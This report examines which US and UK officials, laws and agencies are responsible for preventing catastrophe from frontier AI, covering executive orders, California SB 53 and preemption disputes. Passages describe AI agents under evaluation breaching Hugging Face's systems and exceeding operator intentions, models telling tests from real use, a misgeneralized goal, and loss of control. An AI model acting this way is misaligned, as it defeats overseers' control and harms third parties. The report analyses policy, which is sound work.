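# Who in Government Is Responsible for Preventing Catastrophe from Advanced AI: Executive Orders, Laws, International Declarations and Party Politics

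## What governments are being asked to prevent, and the tools they have

Governments are being asked to prevent the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing mass death or very large damage. Law and politics determine which president, minister, agency or regulator must act, and what powers they have. In late 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, and governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England issued a joint declaration on the risks. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and California passed a law on large AI developers that September. The California law binds companies, Biden's order bound mainly federal officials, and the declaration is not legally binding.

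### Frontier models

General-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, can do many different tasks, while older AI usually did one. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organizations. It estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of developers small.

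Companies have to know whether a law applies to them, so a law needs a firmer threshold than "near the highest level". Some laws therefore count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, but it is only a proxy for capability. It is also becoming a weaker one, because developers now improve models partly by letting them compute for longer when they answer, which the count leaves out. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, relies instead on a classified test of cyber capability.

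### The kinds of catastrophe

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use is the deliberate use of a system to do harm. Malfunctions are failures of the system itself, including behavior its makers never intended. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from widespread use across society. The catastrophes covered here are biological, chemical and cyber attacks, which are forms of malicious use, and loss of control over a system, which is a malfunction. Fraud, deepfakes and unemployment are outside the scope of this report. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harms from general-purpose models, which is close to what others call catastrophic risk.

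Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or very large damage from one AI-related incident. The threshold varies by law; California's is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in property damage. Because the definition covers only single incidents, it leaves out harms that add up slowly. California also leaves out risks from information that people could find in much the same form without a model, such as chemistry that a chatbot repeats from a textbook.

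The worry about biological and chemical weapons is that AI lowers the expertise an attacker needs. A model can explain a procedure, work out why an experiment failed, and supply some of the practical know-how that people otherwise learn in the lab. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which one model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. The study tested knowledge, and an attacker still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and do difficult work by hand. How much the models help in practice is hard to measure. A realistic experiment could breach national security law or the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, so researchers mostly test people on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice.

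The evidence is clearer for cyberattacks. AI systems can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. In one competition, a system found 77% of the flaws the organizers had planted. In November 2025, a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of an intrusion. Defenders use the same ability to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, so a government that suppressed it would also weaken its own defenses.

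Experts disagree most about loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system must have capabilities that could defeat human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The tendency can arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned a goal that fit its training but was not the one the researchers intended. Some experts think that a far more capable system with a wrong goal could cause human extinction. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch the problem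 in time.

In a February 2026 report, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for such a scenario. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI complicated this judgment by breaching the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts were appointed by the UN General Assembly, assessed the incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio, who chaired the February report and co-chairs the panel, said that the three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

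The panel also uses a wider definition, under which control is lost once people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own, even if the loss is temporary. People did stop the agents in the Hugging Face incident, so it falls short of the February definition. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring. Governments now have to deal with recoverable failures as well as the irreversible one that such failures might foreshadow.

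Developers have their own reasons to avoid these harms, but Bengio and colleagues explain why those reasons may be too weak. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, and a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Countries competing over AI face a similar pressure.

### Five instruments

An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a guide for members of Congress, an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated. A president can therefore tell agencies how to use their existing powers but cannot give them new ones. An order affects a company only when an agency carries it out using a power the law already grants. A company that objects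 will often sue the agency. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, courts review what an agency does to carry out an order but not the president's own acts.

A president can issue an executive order quickly, but a later president can revoke it without consulting anybody. Richards gives the example of an April 1992 order in which George H. W. Bush made federal contractors post notices telling employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked it ten months later, George W. Bush restored the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama ended it again in 2009. Biden's AI order lasted under fifteen months. Congress can also nullify an order that rests on power it has delegated to the president, but it cannot directly nullify one that rests on powers the Constitution gives to the president alone.

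A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it can directly impose duties on private companies. It usually names an enforcer. Under California's SB 53, that is the state's Attorney General, who can seek a civil penalty, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, describes the act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary company commitments into rules that officials can monitor and enforce. Repealing a statute requires passing another one, so the duties remain when a new president or governor takes office. However, courts can strike down a statute that violates the constitution, and a federal law can displace a state one, which lawyers call preemption. Major legislation also typically takes years to pass, while the best AI systems improve from month to month.

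Legislatures often leave the detail of a law to a regulator, which fills it in by making rules. Under California's SB 53, for example, the Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation that lets developers meet an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's. It must revoke the regulation if the federal standard stops being equivalent. A rule binds companies much as the statute does, as long as it stays within the power the statute gave the regulator. In the United States, an agency must follow set procedures, and a court can set aside agency action that conflicts with the governing statute. A regulator can repeal its own rule through the proper procedure, and the legislature can override the rule.

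In parliamentary countries, much AI policy comes from ministers. A ministerial policy is a published statement that guides officials on how to use the powers and money their department already has. A company that ignores the policy breaks no law unless a statute requires compliance, so a minister without such a statute has to rely on persuasion, contracts and the threat of legislation. Enforcement is mostly political, through questions and votes in parliament, and the next minister can replace the policy without passing a law.

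A declaration is a joint statement by governments that records shared aims. The International Law Commission, a UN body that clarifies and develops international law, is now studying such agreements. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the provisional definition from the Commission's drafting committee, which covers written agreements that do not themselves create "rights or obligations" under international law. A government that departs from one commits no breach, and no court can hold it to the text. A declaration may still have indirect legal effect, because it can help to interpret a treaty, and a country may make it binding in its own law. It can also lead to further work, as with the *International AI Safety Report*, whose mandate came from the Bletchley summit.

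### Four tasks of responsibility

An official can be "responsible" for preventing an AI catastrophe in four senses, and a government can take on one of these responsibilities while leaving the rest to others.

**Finding out about a danger.** Developers know what problems arose in training and how a model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. They also run models in-house that are more capable than any the public can use. A government can require developers to report to it. According to AGORA's copy of the text, SB 53 requires a developer to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A government can also test advanced models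 itself, through a public body called an AI security institute.

**Deciding whether the danger is acceptable.** Someone has to make this decision on limited evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release predict real-world behavior poorly, and that models increasingly distinguish a test from ordinary use. Acting early may impose useless rules, while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 leaves most of the decision to the developer, which writes its own safety framework, sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and must then follow that framework. Licensing would give the decision to a public authority, which would have to approve a model before a company could release it.

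**Ordering a company to stop** takes legal authority and a practical way to enforce the order. SB 53 gives no California official the power to order a model withdrawn. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Such an order can work when the company runs the model on servers it controls, but it comes too late for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can simply command the other country's companies, and about 65% of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States and 24% from China.

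To hold officials accountable after a decision, voters and legislators need to know who made it and enough about the facts to judge it. Protecting security and trade secrets can require withholding some of that information. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and from 2027 the legislature and governor will receive an annual summary without names. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave a federal standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, access to major new models. The Congressional Research Service points out that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Officials could therefore learn of a danger while outsiders had no way to tell what they had learned or what they did about it.

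### Five positions and four disputed questions

People who want governments to prevent an AI catastrophe disagree about who should be responsible for these tasks. Supporters of executive action want presidents and ministers to use the agencies and powers they already have, because a danger may arrive before a legislature can pass a new law. Supporters of a small federal role want a light national rule to replace differing state laws, so that regulation does not slow American developers. Supporters of duties set by law want legislatures to tell developers what they must do and name an official to enforce it, because companies and presidents can drop voluntary arrangements. Supporters of joint international action argue that governments have to agree on common safeguards because harm from AI crosses borders. Supporters of prohibition want governments to forbid or halt the development of superintelligence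 (AI far more capable than people), at least until there is good reason to think it is safe.

The disagreement is partly about whether a president can legally restrict a model without a new act of Congress, and partly about whether companies and governments can be trusted to keep their promises in a way that anyone can check. Any law's chances also depend on whether voters divide by party over AI safety. The politicians who would have to pass the law may divide along party lines even where their voters do not.

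## Presidents and ministers acting through existing agencies

Supporters of executive action think a president or prime minister already has most of the resources needed to prevent an AI catastrophe: intelligence agencies that know how attackers operate, engineers who can test models, and companies that will usually cooperate when a head of government asks. They would start with these resources and go to the legislature later, if at all. Leaders from both main parties in the United States and Britain have worked roughly this way since 2023.

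### The case for executive action

Much of the case for acting through existing agencies rests on speed. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that, since late 2024, the cyber tasks that frontier models can be relied on to finish had become twice as long every five months, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. If the doubling continued, by the time a bill that took two years to pass became law, models could handle tasks about 28 times as long as when it was drafted. An executive can act in weeks. Trump's order of June 2026 gave agencies 30 days for most of their assignments and 60 for the rest.

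A government can also protect its own systems without a new law or any developer's permission. Narayan reported in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that two British pilot programs used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. Such fixes reduce the damage from an attack whichever model the attacker uses, including one from a company that refuses to cooperate.

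Officials also need secret information to judge whether a model's hacking ability is dangerous, including what attackers can already do and which weaknesses in important networks nobody has repaired. Intelligence agencies hold that information and cannot publish it in a statute or a public rule. They also hear about attacks that the public does not. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in Liam Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). In the United States, the Democratic senator Mark Warner wants the National Security Agency (NSA) to lead the evaluation of frontier models in voluntary partnership with developers, according to the law firm King & Spalding's client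 alert *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

An agency can also change its approach easily, without a legislative vote. A legislature that set a threshold in 2023 would probably have based it on training computation, which has since become a poorer guide to what a model can do. An agency that maintains its own tests can replace them when a new capability appears.

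In a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan argued that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. He said Parliament passed laws to protect children in the mills of the Industrial Revolution, but they achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors at first. This example supports executive action less than it seems to, because Parliament established the inspectorate by statute and gave inspectors the right to enter a mill without the owner's consent. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, relies on developers' permission to test their models.

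### From Biden's order to Trump's

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information relevant to national defense from companies. Under that law, the Department of Commerce could require a developer to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted. The report had to cover the model's training, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how the developer protected them, and the results of the developer's safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genomes, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

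The order aimed these duties at models that might pose a serious risk to security, such as by helping non-experts make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception.

Commerce was collecting reports within about three months, which supports the claim about speed. But the department did not propose a rule to make regular reporting permanent until September 2024, and it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. An executive that wants to bind companies, even under an old statute, must still follow much of the procedure that executive action is supposed to avoid.

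Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed White House advisers to review what agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with a new policy of strengthening America's dominance in AI. The new order also called for an action plan within 180 days, but it gave no official the job of preventing a catastrophe.

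The administration changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release publicly and instead gave access to a limited group of organizations so they could fix their own systems first. Claire Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that Mythos partly inspired a draft order on AI safety. The draft, from May, would reportedly have set up a voluntary 90-day review. According to King & Spalding, citing Politico, the White House withdrew it after David Sacks, formerly its leading AI adviser, urged the president to reconsider. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for a review of up to 30 days.

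### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The arrangements for frontier models are in section 3 of the order. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work among these officials:

| Role | Officials |
|---|---|
| Design the tests and the voluntary framework | Secretary of the Treasury; Secretary of War, through the Director of the NSA; Secretary of Homeland Security, through the head of CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
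| Give advice on that design | White House Chief of Staff, through the National Cyber Director; Assistant to the President for Science and Technology; Secretary of Commerce, through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Director of the NSA |
| Give advice on the threshold | National Cyber Director; Assistant to the President for Science and Technology; Director of CISA; other representatives of the Department of War |

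The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The NSA, part of that department, gathers foreign intelligence from communications and protects the most sensitive government networks, while CISA protects civilian ones. Commerce, which received developers' reports under Biden, now only advises on the framework and is not among the advisers on the threshold. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the arrangement to work as a classified intelligence function, without the public rulemaking that a civilian regulator would normally conduct.

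The officials had 60 days, until August 1, to produce classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", a threshold, and a framework designed with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can then jointly choose the "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

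The order does not define advanced cyber capabilities for developers. Wilson Sonsini points out that it also sets no deadline for the government's answer and promises to share results only "as appropriate". A company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model would have little to base a challenge on. Secret information makes the NSA's judgment better than a legislature's, but it also prevents others from checking that judgment.

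The order counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", which might be banks or electricity companies. Many summaries, including King & Spalding's, instead describe the 30 days as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, a critical analysis of the order, considers press reports of a pre-public review mistaken. It notes that the order doesn't define a trusted partner, limit how long the partners' early access lasts, or set terms on which anybody else gets the model. The developer and the government could limit access to trusted partners indefinitely.

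Officials see the model before any outside partner has it, which is earlier than the summaries suggest and better for safety. But the order does not provide for a check on the version released to the public, and the developer may have changed the model before that release.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that Trump gave up little by including this, because he could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute, and the order invokes none. The disclaimer does not limit the government's other powers. According to Wilson Sonsini, it does not cover export controls, and a model that the NSA singled out for its cyber abilities would be a strong candidate for them. The president also keeps the authority that Biden used to demand information.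 A company deciding whether to volunteer therefore has to consider what the government might do if it declines, especially since the administration made Anthropic withdraw models that same June.

Under the order, no official decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. The framework may help officials find out about a danger and warn the operators of power grids and hospitals, but the developer still decides whether the danger is acceptable. The White House denied that it was overseeing AI models, and said in a social media post that such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, supported the order's aims and said he would make reporting and monitoring mandatory. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

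The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary framework could leave gaps in coverage if a major developer declines to join, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find problems. It also points out that the order provides no new money. For example, the Treasury has to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, but it had not specifically requested funds for that in its 2027 budget.

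Just Security expects the leading firms to want to join, and sees this as the problem. Those firms would help write the rules and choose who gets the best models early, and they could present themselves as the government's trusted partners while smaller competitors were left out. The order mentions only developers as participants in designing the framework. The concern rests on a prediction about how officials and companies will use their discretion, and the analysis acknowledges that the order may have little effect. Still, a legislature or a public rulemaking would at least give competitors and critics a chance to object.

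### Biological risk and loss of control

The NSA's threshold covers only cyber capability. A model that could coach a novice through making a pathogen, or one that tended to escape its operators' control, would fall outside the framework unless it also did well on the cyber tests. Biden's order had covered all three dangers. The Congressional Research Service sees Executive Order 14409 as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as giving systems human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack.

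The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST within the Commerce Department, comes closest to being responsible for biological risk. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Lutnick made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. He told it to reach voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign AI systems, including for hidden backdoors.

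CAISI could therefore discover that a new model would help somebody build a biological weapon, but only if the developer had agreed to the test. It cannot require a test or delay a release if the result is bad. Under Executive Order 14409, its parent agency advises on a framework that covers a different subject.

Responsibility for preventing loss of control is less clearly assigned. Lutnick did not list it among the risks for CAISI to focus on, although his list was not exhaustive. Three days after signing 14409, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security, NSPM-11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the defense and intelligence agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This makes officials responsible for the systems their agencies use. Neither this requirement nor the NSA's threshold gives any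 official the task of preventing a developer from losing control of its own model, as in the Hugging Face incident.

### Britain's ministers and the AI Security Institute

The British government has also acted without an AI statute, but on a wider range of dangers. The AI Security Institute grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit. According to Narayan, it studies the capabilities and risks of the most advanced systems, works with developers to make models safer before release, and gives ministers independent evidence. A minister told the House of Lords that the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models by November 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). The government has also committed £115 million to two programs, one on AI and biosecurity and one on responding to incidents in which AI agents act beyond their instructions.

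Other regulators deal with how people use AI. Narayan told MPs, in an exchange published by Westminster Brief, that Britain would have "robust regulation at the point of use", alongside the institute and a private industry that checks AI systems. Under that approach, a regulator supervises what a hospital or a bank does with a model, but does little about dangers that arise while a developer is still training or testing it.

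On November 29, 2026, the institute wrote to Burnham about the growing risks. In the passages he read to the committee, it said AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was accelerating development. It was "highly uncertain" but believed capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations", as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. Without an in-house technical body, a prime minister would have had to get this assessment from the companies or from outsiders who had not tested the models.

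Burnham could learn from the warning but had less power to act on it. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked the companies to be transparent and responsible, offered them the institute's evaluations, and promised to seek an international agreement. His minister, Narayan, had taken the same approach in October, telling developers in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026): "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This is advice, and developers judge for themselves whether their control is adequate.

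Expert agencies can also make mistakes. The institute was among the organizations whose AI agents went beyond their operators' intentions in the summer of 2026, during a test with internet access. It stopped the relevant work, investigated, published the findings and tightened its security. Narayan told Parliament that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented that summer's incidents, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute deserves credit for its openness, but it made the same error as the companies despite the expertise that is supposed to justify leaving the matter to agencies.

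The minister responsible has changed too. Until July 2026 it was the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, most recently Liz Kendall. Burnham abolished that department when he took office. Ana-Maria Stanciuc's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026) reports that Narayan, until then a junior minister, now attends cabinet. AI policy and dealings with the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former science minister, reports directly to Burnham, who in November also announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. Narayan is a minister of state, a rank below secretary of state, so these changes have brought responsibility closer to the prime minister.

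The AI bill that ministers promised has not appeared. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would legislate the following year, as Tech Monitor reported. He thought the voluntary testing agreements were working but wanted to make them legally binding on the leading developers. He also planned to turn the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, into a body at arm's length from his department. When a member of Parliament asked for a timetable in January 2026, Narayan replied, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions". The King's Speech in May, which lists the government's bills for the session, contained no dedicated AI bill, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted. By September, in a letter to Byrne's committee, Narayan (2026) was keeping "the full range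 of potential interventions under consideration".

Ministers are instead looking at the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October. It covers essential services such as health, energy and water, as well as data centres and companies that manage other organizations' IT, and would require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Narayan said the government was considering how to strengthen these rules against AI-enabled attacks and loss of control, perhaps through near-miss reporting. The bill's duties fall mainly on organizations that an AI system might harm, so unless ministers extend them, the bill would not require a developer whose agent escaped during a test to tell anyone merely because it had built the agent.

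### Whether the arrangements survive a new government

Critics of executive action say that it disappears when the government changes, as happened with Biden's order. When Trump revoked it, he ended the presidential instruction for developers to report to Commerce, although the Defense Production Act had not changed. A company that had built its procedures around those reports could drop them.

Supporters reply that the agencies and their relations with companies have lasted better than the orders. Trump's Commerce Department kept the American institute, though it renamed it and narrowed its focus. In September 2025, eight months after the revocation, OpenAI and Anthropic described security work they had done with CAISI. The British institute, founded by Rishi Sunak's Conservative government in 2023, survived Labour's election victory in 2024 and the change of prime minister in 2026. Burnham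 credited Sunak for it in front of the committee and called it "a global asset". The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* reported that Burnham also reappointed the cybersecurity minister and kept existing policy while abolishing the department that ran it.

Even a friendly reorganization disrupts work. The Institute for Government, which studies how British government works, argues that such changes take time and energy and lead to a loss of focus. The technology department had struggled for influence at first and had only recently settled down when Burnham broke it up.

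So far, the agencies have lasted, which favors the supporters, but the duties placed on companies have not, which favors the critics. Two American administrations and three British prime ministers have found it useful to have people who can test a model, and voluntary testing causes a new leader very little political trouble. Compulsory reporting was a greater burden on companies, and it ended when the president who had ordered it left office. The institutes may have survived partly because they had no power to compel anyone.

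An institute that survives can also lose its access to models. In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. It succeeded, and the institute was soon testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But Britain had needed the goodwill of companies, most of them American, and had to involve the US government as well. Kyle's bill would have given the testing agreements legal force within two years of its announcement, and would have separated the institute from a department that no longer exists.

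## The case for a small government role and one national rule

Supporters of a small government role want AI testing to stay voluntary, while Peter Kyle wanted to make it a legal duty. They think companies, courts and existing agencies can do most of what is needed to prevent a catastrophe. They oppose creating an AI regulator, and they want Congress to stop American states from making their own rules for AI developers. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, have promoted these ideas in Washington. Two think tanks, the Cato Institute and the R Street Institute, have promoted them too.

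Few of them want no rules at all. After Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, Cato's Juan Londono recommended "sensible, light-touch regulation" in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026). He pointed out that anything heavier would have to survive a presidential veto.

### Arguments for restraint

A legislator who writes a rule for a new technology has to guess which dangers will matter, and companies must obey the rule even if the guess is wrong. The R Street Institute, in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, therefore prefers a "try-first" policy to a European "regulate-first" one. Supporters of this approach can point to Colorado. In 2024 the state passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and lending, then replaced it weeks before it was due to take effect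 in June 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

Cruz has proposed a bill that would allow continued experimentation by giving AI developers two-year waivers from regulations, renewable up to four times, according to the lawyers Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A developer could therefore operate under a waiver for ten years. Trial and error suits a hiring tool, whose mistakes a company can find and correct, but it is a poor way to learn whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen, because the first serious error could cause a catastrophe.

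Rules also cost small companies proportionally more. A firm with billions in revenue can pay lawyers to help it follow every state's law, while a start-up with ten employees cannot, so a law aimed at the largest developers may protect them from competitors. In his December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump objected that differing state laws make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". That objection is reasonable for Colorado's original law, which applied to many kinds of business software, but weak for California's SB 53, because a company that can afford to train a model large enough to be covered can also afford to write a safety framework.

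Many supporters care most about the patchwork of state laws. A chatbot has customers in every state, so its developer must either comply with as many as fifty sets of rules or build the product to satisfy the strictest. R Street objects that this lets California and New York set policy for the whole country. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon". The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have sometimes struck down state laws that interfere with that commerce. These arguments support having one national rule but don't settle what it should require, because a strict national law would end the patchwork as well as a light one would.

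Another argument is competition with China. The December order describes the United States as being in a race with its adversaries and able to win only if its companies are free of "cumbersome regulation". R Street warned that a 291-page bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would give China the lead. If a Chinese developer built the most capable model first, that model would also be beyond the reach of American law. But China regulates its own developers heavily. Since 2023 it has required public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register before release. China would gain from American rules only if they slowed developers more than its own rules do, and SB 53 does not require developers to get anyone's approval.

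China's system is also the main example in the argument about political abuse. Turner Loesel's *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, describes how the system grew from a fairly light 2022 requirement that internet platforms register their algorithms. Over time, regulators began to withhold approval until a model satisfied them on safety and on "core socialist values". Loesel thinks an American approval process could go the same way, because officials who can hold up a company's revenue can demand concessions. One administration might ask for safeguards against cyberweapons, and a later one might ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. The danger is greatest where officials can block a release, since they have much less to bargain with when a company only has to report accidents.

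### The order of December 2025

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, instead directs federal agencies to pressure states through lawsuits, grants and federal rules until Congress passes a national standard.

The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Attorney General established it on January 9, 2026, in the memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The law firm Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the task force cannot void a law itself. A court must grant an injunction, and the standard for getting one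 early in a case is demanding.

The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The disclosure category matters most for catastrophic risk because laws such as SB 53 work largely by making developers publish and report information. Once the list is published, the Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.

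States with laws on the list would also lose access to some money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections in places without good service. They would lose only the money not needed for building networks, and only as far as federal law allows. Under the order, other agencies must also consider similar conditions for their discretionary grants. A state that already has an AI law might have to promise not to enforce it while it receives the grant money.

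For the longer term, the order asked Sacks and the president's science adviser to draft a recommendation for a law that would preempt conflicting state laws. They could not propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most aspects of data centers and computing infrastructure, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The order allowed for further exceptions but did not name catastrophic risk as one. These exceptions apply only to the recommendation, so they do not restrict the task force. However, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House said it would not target state laws meant to prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

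### The framework of March 2026

The White House published its recommendations on March 20, 2026. They fill a few pages and contain no draft statute. Sacks summarized the priorities as "5 Cs". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) lists these as child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness.

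Under the framework, Congress would not create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Existing agencies would oversee AI in the fields they know, with the help of standards written by industry. Congress would preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could not regulate AI development or penalize a developer for a third party's unlawful conduct with its model. They could still enforce general laws against fraud and consumer harm, decide where data centers go, and set rules for their own use of AI.

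Under the framework, Congress would ensure that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand what frontier models can do. Those agencies would plan for any security concerns and consult developers. The framework includes no requirement that developers report anything to them, and Cooper and colleagues note that it does not deal in detail with AI that acts without human authority.

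The patchwork argument therefore leads to the odd result that state laws on frontier developers would give way to a national standard with no specific duty for those developers to prevent a catastrophe. R Street, which supports the framework, expects preemption to apply especially to "large frontier AI labs and models", while many other state laws would probably survive. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said preemption works only "if federal law effectively replaces what states have built".

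### A year of lawsuits and delays

Congress has not passed a law preempting state AI laws. The Senate rejected a moratorium on them by 99 votes to 1 in 2025, and in March 2026 more than 50 Republican state lawmakers asked the White House to stop trying to block their laws. A bipartisan House draft in June proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its sponsors have since been rewriting it to let stronger state laws stand.

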